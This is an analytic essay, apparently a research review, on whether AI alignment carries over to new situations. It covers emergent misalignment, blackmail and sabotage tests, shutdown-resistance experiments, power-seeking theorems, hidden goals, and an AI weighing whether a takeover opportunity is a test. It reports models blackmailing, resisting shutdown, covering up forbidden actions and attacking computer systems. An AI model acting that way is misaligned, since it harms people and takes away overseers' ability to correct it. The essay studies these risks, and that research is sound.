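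Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during fine-tuning. By the eighth of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 percent of the coding task with either seed, and its other answers had not yet become measurably worse. In five of the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, a developer could have stopped early, kept at least 90 percent of the new skill and avoided the measured misalignment. Longer training on the same examples spread bad behavior to other subjects, whereas in Elliott and colleagues' cheese game it replaced a wrong goal with the right one. Early stopping helps only developers who are already testing for the bad behavior, because others would not know when to stop.

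### One label for several kinds of bad behavior

If narrow training gave every model the same hidden goal, the models should misbehave in similar ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) collected 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination, dangerous content and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They removed test items on the same subject as the training data to avoid counting behavior that the training had directly taught.

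The control models showed almost no effect, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain the effect in the other models. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers often misbehaved in different ways. Domingues and colleagues describe earlier work that found a similar difference. In that work, models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to recommend harmful things. These differences count against a single hidden goal. But Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences they found may come from the random seed.

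The effect is also sensitive to details unrelated to good or bad conduct. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of the apparent cure came from a difference in response length. Once the good and bad examples were equally long, the researchers could switch the models repeatedly between misaligned and aligned. A model with a firmly held goal would presumably be harder to switch.

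*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three methods of preventing bad behavior made it rarer, but what remained appeared when a prompt contained certain triggers. Even some entirely harmless prompts triggered it. Such a model is close to what Ebtekar and colleagues call "saferous", because it behaves well until a particular condition changes.

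### Teaching reasons and teaching the test

A model that behaved well in training can behave badly in a new situation, even when nobody trained it to. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests in which an AI agent in a fictional scenario could advance its assigned goal, or avoid being shut down, by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. Models from several companies sometimes did so. Some of their written reasoning was that the model had to act because being shut down would prevent it from serving its assigned goal.

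*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces Claude's failures mainly to a gap in its training. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools and could only talk. This was enough for a chatbot, but it did not cover the conditions the models faced when people began using them as agents. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in this position falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that behave badly.

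Researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate across the three tests. A *token* is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehavior in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
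| The same kind of dilemma, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The examples in the second row all show an AI behaving correctly in situations very similar to the tests, yet training on them removed less than a third of the misbehavior. Adding reasons helped far more. The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much test-like data, even though the AI in it only gives advice and the person asking makes the choice. The quality of the advice mattered too. When Kutasov and colleagues did not have Claude revise each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, misbehavior was 19 percent instead of 1 percent.

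The last two rows look equally good, but the models differed in separate automated audits. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehavior in these audits, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior. Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Training on test-like cases also made the tests worse as evidence, because little misbehavior in them no longer indicated good behavior elsewhere.

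Kutasov and colleagues had some success training models on material that did not resemble the tests. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In models trained this way, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations also helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

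Some results suggest that what the model learned in training did not carry over to all of its behavior. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models still answered questions about values differently depending on whether they were asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. The experiments used older models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out that their tests miss situations in which Claude would take harmful actions.

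### Where alignment training fades

OpenAI had less success with training on documents. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and the third on neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

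On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the version trained on examples of AIs making good choices did best, and the one trained on examples of bad choices did worst. In most conversation tests, those two versions did about equally well, and at least as well as the version trained on neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, all three had about the same average score. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped in conversation by making the subject of alignment more prominent, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. If so, the models did not carry the specific behavior described in the documents over into conversation.

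The two companies' results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic used documents describing the character it wanted Claude to have, then added other safety training, while OpenAI used documents about fictional AIs without adding other safety training. Nobody has tested the effect of each difference separately.

OpenAI took its documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026), which had found that such text made models behave better at first but gave little protection against later training. All four of the paper's models, including one trained on extra text about well-behaved AIs, developed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, one of which consisted of bad medical advice.

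Developers do better with problems that they can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The new tests still covered problems that someone had already identified, so they were closer to the training conditions than a kind of failure nobody has seen would be.

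In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, is less hopeful. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. His assessment is broader and more recent than the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*, but it is compatible with them, since training on reasons can generalize better than the alternatives and still fail in many situations.

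### Whether a model's choices fit one set of preferences

A model that misbehaves in a new situation might still have stable preferences that explain what it does. Economists can test for this without knowing what the preferences are, and *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews attempts to apply such tests to language models.

One test concerns a model's beliefs. Suppose a model says there is a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and a 50 percent chance of no rain. If it bets according to these beliefs, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It has spent $1.10 on tickets that will pay exactly $1 in total, so it is certain to lose 10 cents. This example illustrates the simplest form of coherence argument. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent can avoid every such guaranteed loss if and only if its stated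 chances obey the rules of probability.

Another test concerns choices. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and bread:

- When apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves.
- When apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves.

Each time, the basket it chose on the other occasion would have cost only $8. So the first choice implies that it prefers the first basket, and the second implies the opposite. No stable goal under which more food is better can explain both choices. Sydney Afriat proved that a set of such choices is consistent with maximizing some utility function if and only if it contains no contradictions of this kind, including those that run through longer chains of choices. One measure of consistency, on which fully consistent choices score 1, gives these two choices a score of 0.8 because the rejected basket cost 80 percent of the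 budget.

Andrews reports that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, averaged more than 0.997 on such tests, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. The tests offered only two goods and few budgets, so the model had few opportunities to contradict itself. Results with risky choices are mixed. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility theory, the conditions under which an agent's choices can be described as maximizing expected utility. In 2026, Tak and colleagues found widespread violations, but fewer in models that reasoned more before answering.

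More capable models may therefore come closer to being as-if maximizers. That would make them easier to describe, but we would still have to find out what they maximize. Mazeika and colleagues found that the goals implied by models' choices were sometimes unappealing, and Andrews stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals. Many utility functions can fit the same finite set of choices but predict different next choices. As with Brown and Young's maze agents, a consistent ranking need not reflect the goal that training rewarded.

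It's also unclear whether the tests measure the preferences of the model or of the role it is playing. A 2025 study by Wen found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert substantially reduced its consistency. Andrews recommends testing one role at a time, since there is no obvious reason for a model's choices to be consistent across roles. If the maximizer is a role, its answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence about what the same model will do in another role, particularly when it can act as well as talk.

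### Systematic and random errors

Preference tests ask whether a model's choices fit together. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead gave a model the same task many times and asked whether it failed in the same way. They divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. *Variance* is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues use the term *error-incoherence* for the share of total error that comes from variance. They associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and variance with something more like an industrial accident.

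For coding tasks, they checked which of a set of automatic tests each attempt passed. Suppose a model's code passes one of these tests in a fraction p of attempts, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average result is p and the right result is 1, so

(1 − p) = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

If the code never passes, the error is 1 and all of it is bias. If it passes nine times out of ten, the error is 0.10, with 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance, so error-incoherence is 90 percent. For a single test, error-incoherence is the success rate. A model can therefore score high on incoherence because it rarely fails.

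Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually running each at least 30 times. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its error. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or coding task. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were considerably more random. This comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that, on some questions, long reasoning makes more of the wrong answers look plausible for any model.

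The effect of a model's size is less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post, points out that in the Gemma 3 family, the random share of errors fell with size on four of five groups of questions. A reply on behalf of the paper concedes that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing overstated the results' implications for alignment.

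In an artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the models got larger, which they interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it steadily. That would fit Millidge's expectation that systems acquire good intentions before the skill to act on them. But every training example showed movement toward the same intended goal, so the models had no rival goal to learn. The small models' bias came from lack of ability, as the critical post objects.

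Systematic error alone is therefore poor evidence of an unintended goal. It can also come from ignorance, and a wrong goal can lead to varied actions. The critical post also argues that the paper assumes away models that deceive people to pursue a hidden goal. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that such a model would count as biased because it would consistently achieve an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the model acts on its goal. But if it behaved well in every test, researchers would measure no error to divide into bias and variance.

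The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training on them rewarded roughly the intended goal. They worry that when training rewards a different goal, that difference will come to cause most of the errors as models improve. For example, an AI that learned to predict an engineer's faulty labels would become more reliably wrong about the code that the engineer misjudges. Their results support a forecast of erratic failures on long tasks whose goals developers can specify well, but provide much less evidence about tasks whose goals are hard to specify.

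### Shutdown tests and the wording of instructions

Shutdown tests can make a model look as though it wants to survive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told 13 models, partway through a set of math problems, that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 percent of cases.

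Clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown. An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when the prompt added that models should comply even if doing so interfered with their current task. It resisted 2 percent of the time when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

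In a 2025 reanalysis, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions either explained how to comply or gave the reason for the shutdown, that a more capable system would replace the model. A model trying to survive should have resisted at least as much after learning this reason. The original results therefore look more like the effect of conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to shut down, than of a goal of survival. Grok 4's 67 percent is harder to explain this way, because the prompt had already specified which instruction took priority.

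### Which conduct carried over

The advice experiment is the best evidence that intended behavior can carry over to situations outside training. Its training data differed from the blackmail tests in both format and role, and the improvement also appeared in separate audits. The methods of Chen and colleagues provide further evidence, but in conditions closer to those of training.

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of unintended behavior carrying over to new situations. Training on flawed code changed models' answers about philosophy and friendship. But most of their answers remained acceptable, and the kind of bad behavior varied with the training data, so the models seem to have learned something more like a tendency than a goal. The blackmail tests came closer to showing goal-directed misbehavior, since some models deliberately chose harmful means to achieve a goal they had been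 assigned. The restraint that the models had shown in conversation did not carry over to those tests.

OpenAI's documents had no lasting effect on agents in either direction. The random errors in *The Hot Mess of AI* don't show carry-over of either kind of conduct. Neither do the preference tests, which measure whether a model's choices are consistent with each other but don't establish that they fit the intended goal. Most of the shutdown results don't show carry-over either, because the models' behavior depended heavily on how clear their instructions were.

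A decisive test between Soares and Millidge requires a model that has no reason to think people are checking, and none of this evidence meets that condition. OpenAI notes that training on documents about alignment might make a model better at recognizing tests instead of making it better behaved. Researchers have often relied on a model's written reasoning to judge what it was trying to do, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team now examines models' internal activity directly, partly to find out what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

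## What arguments for AI catastrophe assume about new situations

No experiment has shown how an AI system behaves when it has a real chance to take control from people and expects to succeed. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, are largely forecasts about that situation. They come in three versions, which writers often combine:

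- The *as-if argument* predicts that training will remove behavior that leads to obvious losses. An advanced AI will then act as if it were maximizing expected utility, and most maximizers seek power.
- The *mechanism argument* predicts that training will give an AI a goal and the ability to plan, and that the AI will keep pursuing the goal in conditions its training did not cover.
- The *ignorance argument* starts from the premise that training does not settle what an AI will do in such conditions, and treats this as the danger.

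Winter objected that success in one set of conditions supports predictions only about similar conditions. This point weakens the as-if argument, does not affect most of the mechanism argument, and is the main premise of the ignorance argument.

### Why avoiding losses need not produce a maximizer

Yudkowsky put the as-if argument in terms of selection in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi to whichever city it prefers to the one it is in. If it starts in Berkeley, it takes three taxis and ends up back in Berkeley, $150 poorer. Yudkowsky expects any strong and general process of improvement to remove waste like this, whether training penalizes it, programmers fix it or the agent notices it. Levine repeated the reasoning in September 2026,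 suggesting that competition may select for agents that look like maximizers even if nobody designed them that way.

The mathematics comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. An agent's choices between gambles maximize expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
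- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: an agent that prefers A to B still does so after someone mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other such gamble.

Losses do not appear in the theorem, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley stresses in his 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*. Defenders of the argument connect the conditions to losses with *money pumps*, which are series of trades that leave an agent worse off if it violates a condition. The taxi rides are a money pump for agents that violate transitivity.

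Selection can remove the waste caused by circular preferences only if that waste occurs during training. Suppose training offered rides from Berkeley to San Francisco and from San Francisco to San Jose, but never from San Jose to Berkeley. An agent with circular preferences would then behave exactly like one that ranks San Jose first, San Francisco second and Berkeley last. Both rules would be eligible in Nelson and Winter's sense, and nobody could tell them apart until someone offered the missing ride. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a process might be strong enough to produce an advanced agent but still leave some inconsistency in it, which would persist unless the agent corrected it.

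Money pumps may also be rare in practice. To run one, someone must know the agent's preferences and be able to offer the right trades in the right order. Most people who take advantage of others lie to them or use superior bargaining power, and both methods work just as well on a perfect maximizer. Some successful organizations also have circular preferences. If three directors rank three projects in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies continue to decide by majority vote, so either the losses are small or the benefits outweigh them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Laibson and Yariv on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences do not fit expected utility theory.

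Thornley's main objection, which concerns completeness, would hold even if training included every possible series of trades. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when offered the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. It differs from indifference because an indifferent person would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album.

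Such a person could start with the egg and the dollar, swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against a preference, but the person ends up a dollar poorer. The person can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would keep the album. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent against every money pump for completeness. It also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices.

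An agent with preferential gaps can't be an expected utility maximizer, because it violates completeness. But if it follows the policy, it loses nothing that selection could penalize. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published the best-developed money pumps for the other three conditions, but they assume completeness, so they don't apply to this agent either.

### What selection for coherence would favor

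Even if an AI did maximize expected utility, we could predict little about its behavior from that alone, because we can describe any behavior as maximizing some utility function. For example, a creature that twitches on the ground maximizes a function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. To make a prediction, we have to say which utility functions are plausible.

Grace (2021) gives the best reply to these objections in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argues that the need to avoid waste can make some behaviors more likely without ruling any out. An inconsistent agent has an incentive to make itself more consistent, its makers have an incentive to do the same, and more consistent agents may outcompete it.

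In one of her examples, a software assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It pays $2 more to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for less access than it had for $5. If the assistant prefers saving money, it has a reason to change even before anyone exploits it repeatedly, although an observer could imagine an odd goal that this purchase serves.

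This partly answers Winter. A system that can think through unfamiliar trades can correct some inconsistencies before they lead to losses. Grace also expects the corrections to be modest. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from 10 to 15 blue ones will probably settle on a figure like 12, and is unlikely to come to care only about its own twitches.

But Grace doesn't know how strong these pressures are, and notes that humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. Tan and colleagues add that exact maximization takes an impossible amount of computation for many utility functions, so an agent may do better by approximating. Even if the pressures are strong, they make an agent better at pursuing roughly what it already pursued, and give it no reason to adopt one goal over another.

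Which way training pushes an AI also depends on the reward. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) considers a painkiller that cures headaches but has a 50 percent chance of killing the patient. Developers could penalize an AI for prescribing it even when the patient recovers. Training that penalizes unacceptable risks can produce an AI that does not maximize the expected value of outcomes. Becoming such a maximizer would reduce the AI's reward, so training would push it away from becoming one.

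Incomplete preferences might even make AI safer. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small mazes to be neutral between longer and shorter games, so that they had no reason to delay shutdown. Thorstad reports that the agents scored close to the maximum for neutrality and for collecting coins in whatever time they had. But he points out that such an agent extends the game only half the time, even if extending it would yield many more coins. Competition on performance would push developers to train this neutrality away, which is one of the pressures Grace describes.

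### From maximizing to seeking power

The as-if argument still needs a step connecting maximizing to danger. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For example, money gives a person power, and physical restraint takes it away. They prove that in many environments where someone can switch an agent off, the best policy for most reward functions is to keep options open and stay running. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that are not optimal. The extended result holds if the process producing an agent's decisions is *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing the goal can redirect the decisions toward many different outcomes.

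"Most reward functions" refers to a count of all possible goals, but developers train systems toward particular goals rather than choosing them at random. The count would be a good guide to trained systems only if training had little influence on their goals in the situation being considered.

Thorstad also argues that an AI may have many goals, and that staying in operation can help with one while conflicting with another, such as respecting people's wishes. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals. For example, an AI that cared even moderately about human welfare would have a strong reason to accept shutdown if continuing to operate would kill everyone. We need to know an AI's goals and how it weighs them to predict that it would resist shutdown.

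*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the argument but also stresses its limits as a source of predictions. It concludes that the tendency to seek power predicts more about AI systems' behavior if they will have chances to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. This is plausible because a small gain in power can provoke opponents and use up resources, whereas an agent that nobody could oppose would face fewer of these problems. The as-if argument is therefore most informative about situations where an AI could gain such power, which training cannot safely include.

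### A goal that keeps operating

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo and colleagues argue that training will probably give highly capable AI systems broad goals that differ from the intended ones. Such a system would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behavior. The high reward it earned would strengthen those goals, since they motivated the good behavior. Once the system noticed that training had ended, it would seek power more directly, perhaps in ways it had never tried.

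This forecast is closer to Tooby and Cosmides's view that animals carry out the adaptations they inherited, as hatchlings do on a lit beach, than to the view that success in training shows a system will do whatever is best in new conditions. Winter likewise thought that an economist who knew a firm's rules could predict its response to a slump. If an AI has the goal that Ngo and colleagues describe and can recognize an opportunity to pursue it, Winter's objection gives us no reason to think it won't.

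The objection applies to the earlier claim that training will give an AI such a goal, because an AI that behaves well only to avoid penalties can earn the same reward as one that cares about people. The process that Ngo and colleagues describe would strengthen whichever motive is present, so it doesn't explain why an unintended goal would arise first.

A good test record may reveal little about whether a system has a hidden goal. Suppose we think there is a 10 percent chance that it has one. If a system with a hidden goal would pass every test, the chance is still 10 percent after a million passes. If such a system would fail one test in a thousand on average, a thousand passes lower the chance to about 4 percent.

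Defending the mechanism argument requires evidence about which goals training produces. The maze experiments and the blackmail tests provide some, but the systems tested could not have caused a catastrophe. Levine notes that agents trained by reinforcement learning often do not adopt reward as their goal, and says a theory that predicted what they adopt instead would be an important advance. Tan and colleagues observe that researchers have used reasoning about training both to suggest how deceptive behavior could develop and to argue that deceptive alignment is unlikely. Such reasoning also depends on guesses about how people will build future systems.

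### When any goal that fits training is equally likely

Skepticism about all such predictions can also be used to argue that AI is dangerous. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critical response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, takes their core argument to be that we cannot predict what AI systems will do later. But an AI whose behavior we can't predict might be harmless, so the argument also needs a reason to think that most of the possibilities are dangerous.

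Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address shutdown in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions under which an agent's actions in training would have been the best available. For the game CoinRun, the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level. They assume that the agent learns one function from the set and that each is equally likely.

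The agent then enters a new situation. One action shuts it down, which puts it in a final state that it visits only once. Other actions lead to states it never saw in training. Some of these are *recurrent*, meaning the agent can follow a policy that keeps returning to them. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative and that the agent gives later rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones.

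Suppose a reward counts 10 percent less for each step the agent has to wait, and that the agent can reach a recurrent state in one step and stay there. It then values that state at

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10

times the reward for a single visit. If the shutdown state has a reward of 50 and the recurrent state has a reward of 3, shutting down is worth 50 and staying on is worth 30, so the agent shuts down. The table shows what happens if someone swaps the two rewards.

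| Reward function | Reward for shutdown state | Reward for recurrent state | Value of shutting down | Value of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 3 | 50 | 30 |
| Swapped | 3 | 50 | 3 | 500 |

Swapping the rewards for shutdown and the recurrent state makes the agent avoid shutdown. This works for any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice, as long as the agent can return to the recurrent state often enough. Because the agent can collect the recurrent state's reward more than once, shutdown can be best only if its reward is higher. The swap gives the higher reward to the recurrent state, where the agent can collect it repeatedly.

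Training can't distinguish between the two functions, because the agent visited neither state in training. If one is in the training-compatible set, so is the other, and by assumption the agent is equally likely to have learned either.

With nine recurrent states, each function that favors shutdown has nine swapped versions that do not. No two functions share a swapped version, because moving the highest reward among the nine recurrent states back to the shutdown state always undoes the swap. So at most one function in ten favors shutdown. In general, with n suitable recurrent states, at least n/(n + 1) of the functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

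In this argument, Winter's premise supports the case for risk. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training puts no limits on an agent's rewards in states the agent did not visit. They then add probabilities, which neither Winter nor Bellot and colleagues did, and their prediction of danger depends on those probabilities.

The proof also requires the other assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list as matters for future work. Suppose rewards can be negative, and the shutdown state has a reward of −1 and the recurrent state a reward of −2. Shutting down is then worth −1 and staying on is worth −20. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth −2 and staying on is worth −10, so the agent still prefers to shut down. With many recurrent states, one of them would probably have a positive reward, but the nine-in-ten guarantee would no longer hold.

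Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training. But an AI with a chance to seize control would still be surrounded by familiar things, such as computers, documents and people, and its training would have affected how it values them. Avoiding shutdown is also not necessarily catastrophic, because the theorem compares shutting down with everything else the agent could do, some of which may be harmless.

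### Whether learned concepts settle new cases

Thorstad objects mainly to the assumption that all the reward functions that fit an AI's training are equally likely. In his example, someone comes across an unattended albino pet snake. They could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Most people have never faced this choice, but they have learned that stealing is wrong, so they walk away. If an AI were equally likely to have learned any of the reward functions, each additional way to misbehave would make it less likely to walk away. Thorstad points out that current AI systems learn concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases, so a system that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

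He is right that the assumption can't hold in general. If it did, good behavior in training would tell us nothing about new cases, and a language model would be about as likely to assist with an unfamiliar crime as to refuse. We can see how much depends on this by supposing that with probability q the AI has learned a concept that leads it to accept shutdown, and that otherwise its reward function is a random draw as before. With nine recurrent states, the chance that it accepts shutdown is then at most

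q + (1 − q) / 10

If q is 0.9, the limit is 91 percent, and if q is 0.2, it is 28 percent. Most of the forecast now depends on q, which the theorem doesn't help us estimate.

Thorstad's examples, however, are close to training. Human writing contains many discussions of theft and snakes, and the color of a snake has little to do with why stealing is wrong. He grants that training may include little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and he supports adding more. But a chance to escape human control, unlike a snake's color, could also be relevant to the concept the AI learned. An AI might have learned to accept shutdown, or to accept it only when people can enforce it. If people could always enforce shutdown during training, the AI's behavior there would be consistent with both.

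The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that each side is partly right. Models trained on flawed code applied what they had learned to unrelated subjects, but the resulting behavior was harmful. Evidence that a system generalizes from concepts counts against treating all rewards as equally likely, but it doesn't show that the system has learned the right concepts.

A shutdown request can also change what an AI believes. Suppose continuing a task is worth 10 to an AI, and it thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that it values at −10,000. The expected loss is 1, so it continues. If an urgent request from its operators raises the chance to 1 in 100, the expected loss becomes 100 and the AI should shut down. Thorstad uses this kind of reasoning against a separate theorem of Thornley's, which implies that agents will prevent shutdown if they prefer the outcome without it.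 The reasoning works only if the AI regards the disaster as a loss and trusts the people who warn it. An AI that wanted control for itself might instead conclude from the request that it had to act soon.

### Whether a chance to seize control is a new situation

In online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish conditions before and after AI becomes able to kill everyone if it prefers to. Developers must align an AI before that point, and its alignment must then "carry over to different conditions", according to a passage reproduced in discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. People can observe failures and try again before AI has that ability, but a later failure may leave nobody able to try again.

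A difference in conditions matters only if the AI's good behavior depends on what has changed. An AI that is honest whether or not anyone can punish it may treat a chance to seize control as one more case where it should be honest. But an AI that behaves well only because it expects penalties would lose its reason to behave well if it had the same chance. We therefore need to know something about how the AI works to tell whether the situation is outside the selecting environment in the relevant sense.

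Developers can widen the selecting environment by giving the AI simulated opportunities to seize control. These tests are most useful if the AI can't tell whether an opportunity is real. Suppose an AI values success at 100 and getting caught at −1, and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it is in a test. Trying has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1, so it tries, and if it is in a test, the developers catch it. But the AI might do better to wait for an opportunity that is more clearly real. A more capable AI may also notice flaws in a simulation more easily.

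Barrington calls the differences between simulated and real conditions the *simulation gap*, and proposes absolute prohibitions on extremely harmful acts as a safeguard against it. In one design, part of an AI suggests actions and another part vetoes those with unacceptable risks. The veto would give some protection if the suggestions changed in new conditions. But the part with the veto also learned in training, so developers need a reason to think its judgments will carry over to those conditions.

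Continuing to train an AI while it is in use would let developers correct failures that their simulations missed, just as a slump restarts selection among firms. This works if people notice each failure and can still change the system. It is also risky if the system learns by trial and error, since some acts must not be tried even once. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* mocks the idea that engineers can stop worrying about a space probe because it has an antenna for software updates. Some failures would disable the antenna. An AI that resists correction would likewise disable the developers' planned means of correcting it.

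Markets and evolution can rely on failure because some participants survive it. British power companies, for example, could learn to bid by trial and error because their mistakes cost them little. If an AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to seize control at each opportunity, people would have to watch about 3,000 opportunities to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an attempt. If the first successful attempt is irreversible, people can't use it to improve the next system.

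This is the strongest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, and Winter's objection doesn't apply to it because it doesn't predict what the AI will do. It shows that a mistaken prediction could do great harm and that trial and error may not be available to correct it. It does not show that the first trial will fail, since space probes sometimes work after extreme preparation. To get from an unrepeatable trial to near-certain catastrophe, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that alignment probably won't carry over, which depends on which goals training produces. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the claim, which it attributes to Yudkowsky, that the chance is above 98 percent. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says it leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over,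 and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

The last of these affects whether the trial can be repeated. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. If AI systems gain power gradually, some may be able to take over one company's computers before any can take over the world. People could survive these smaller takeovers and learn from them. An AI might also attempt a takeover with only a 10 percent chance of success if it expected stronger rivals to appear soon.

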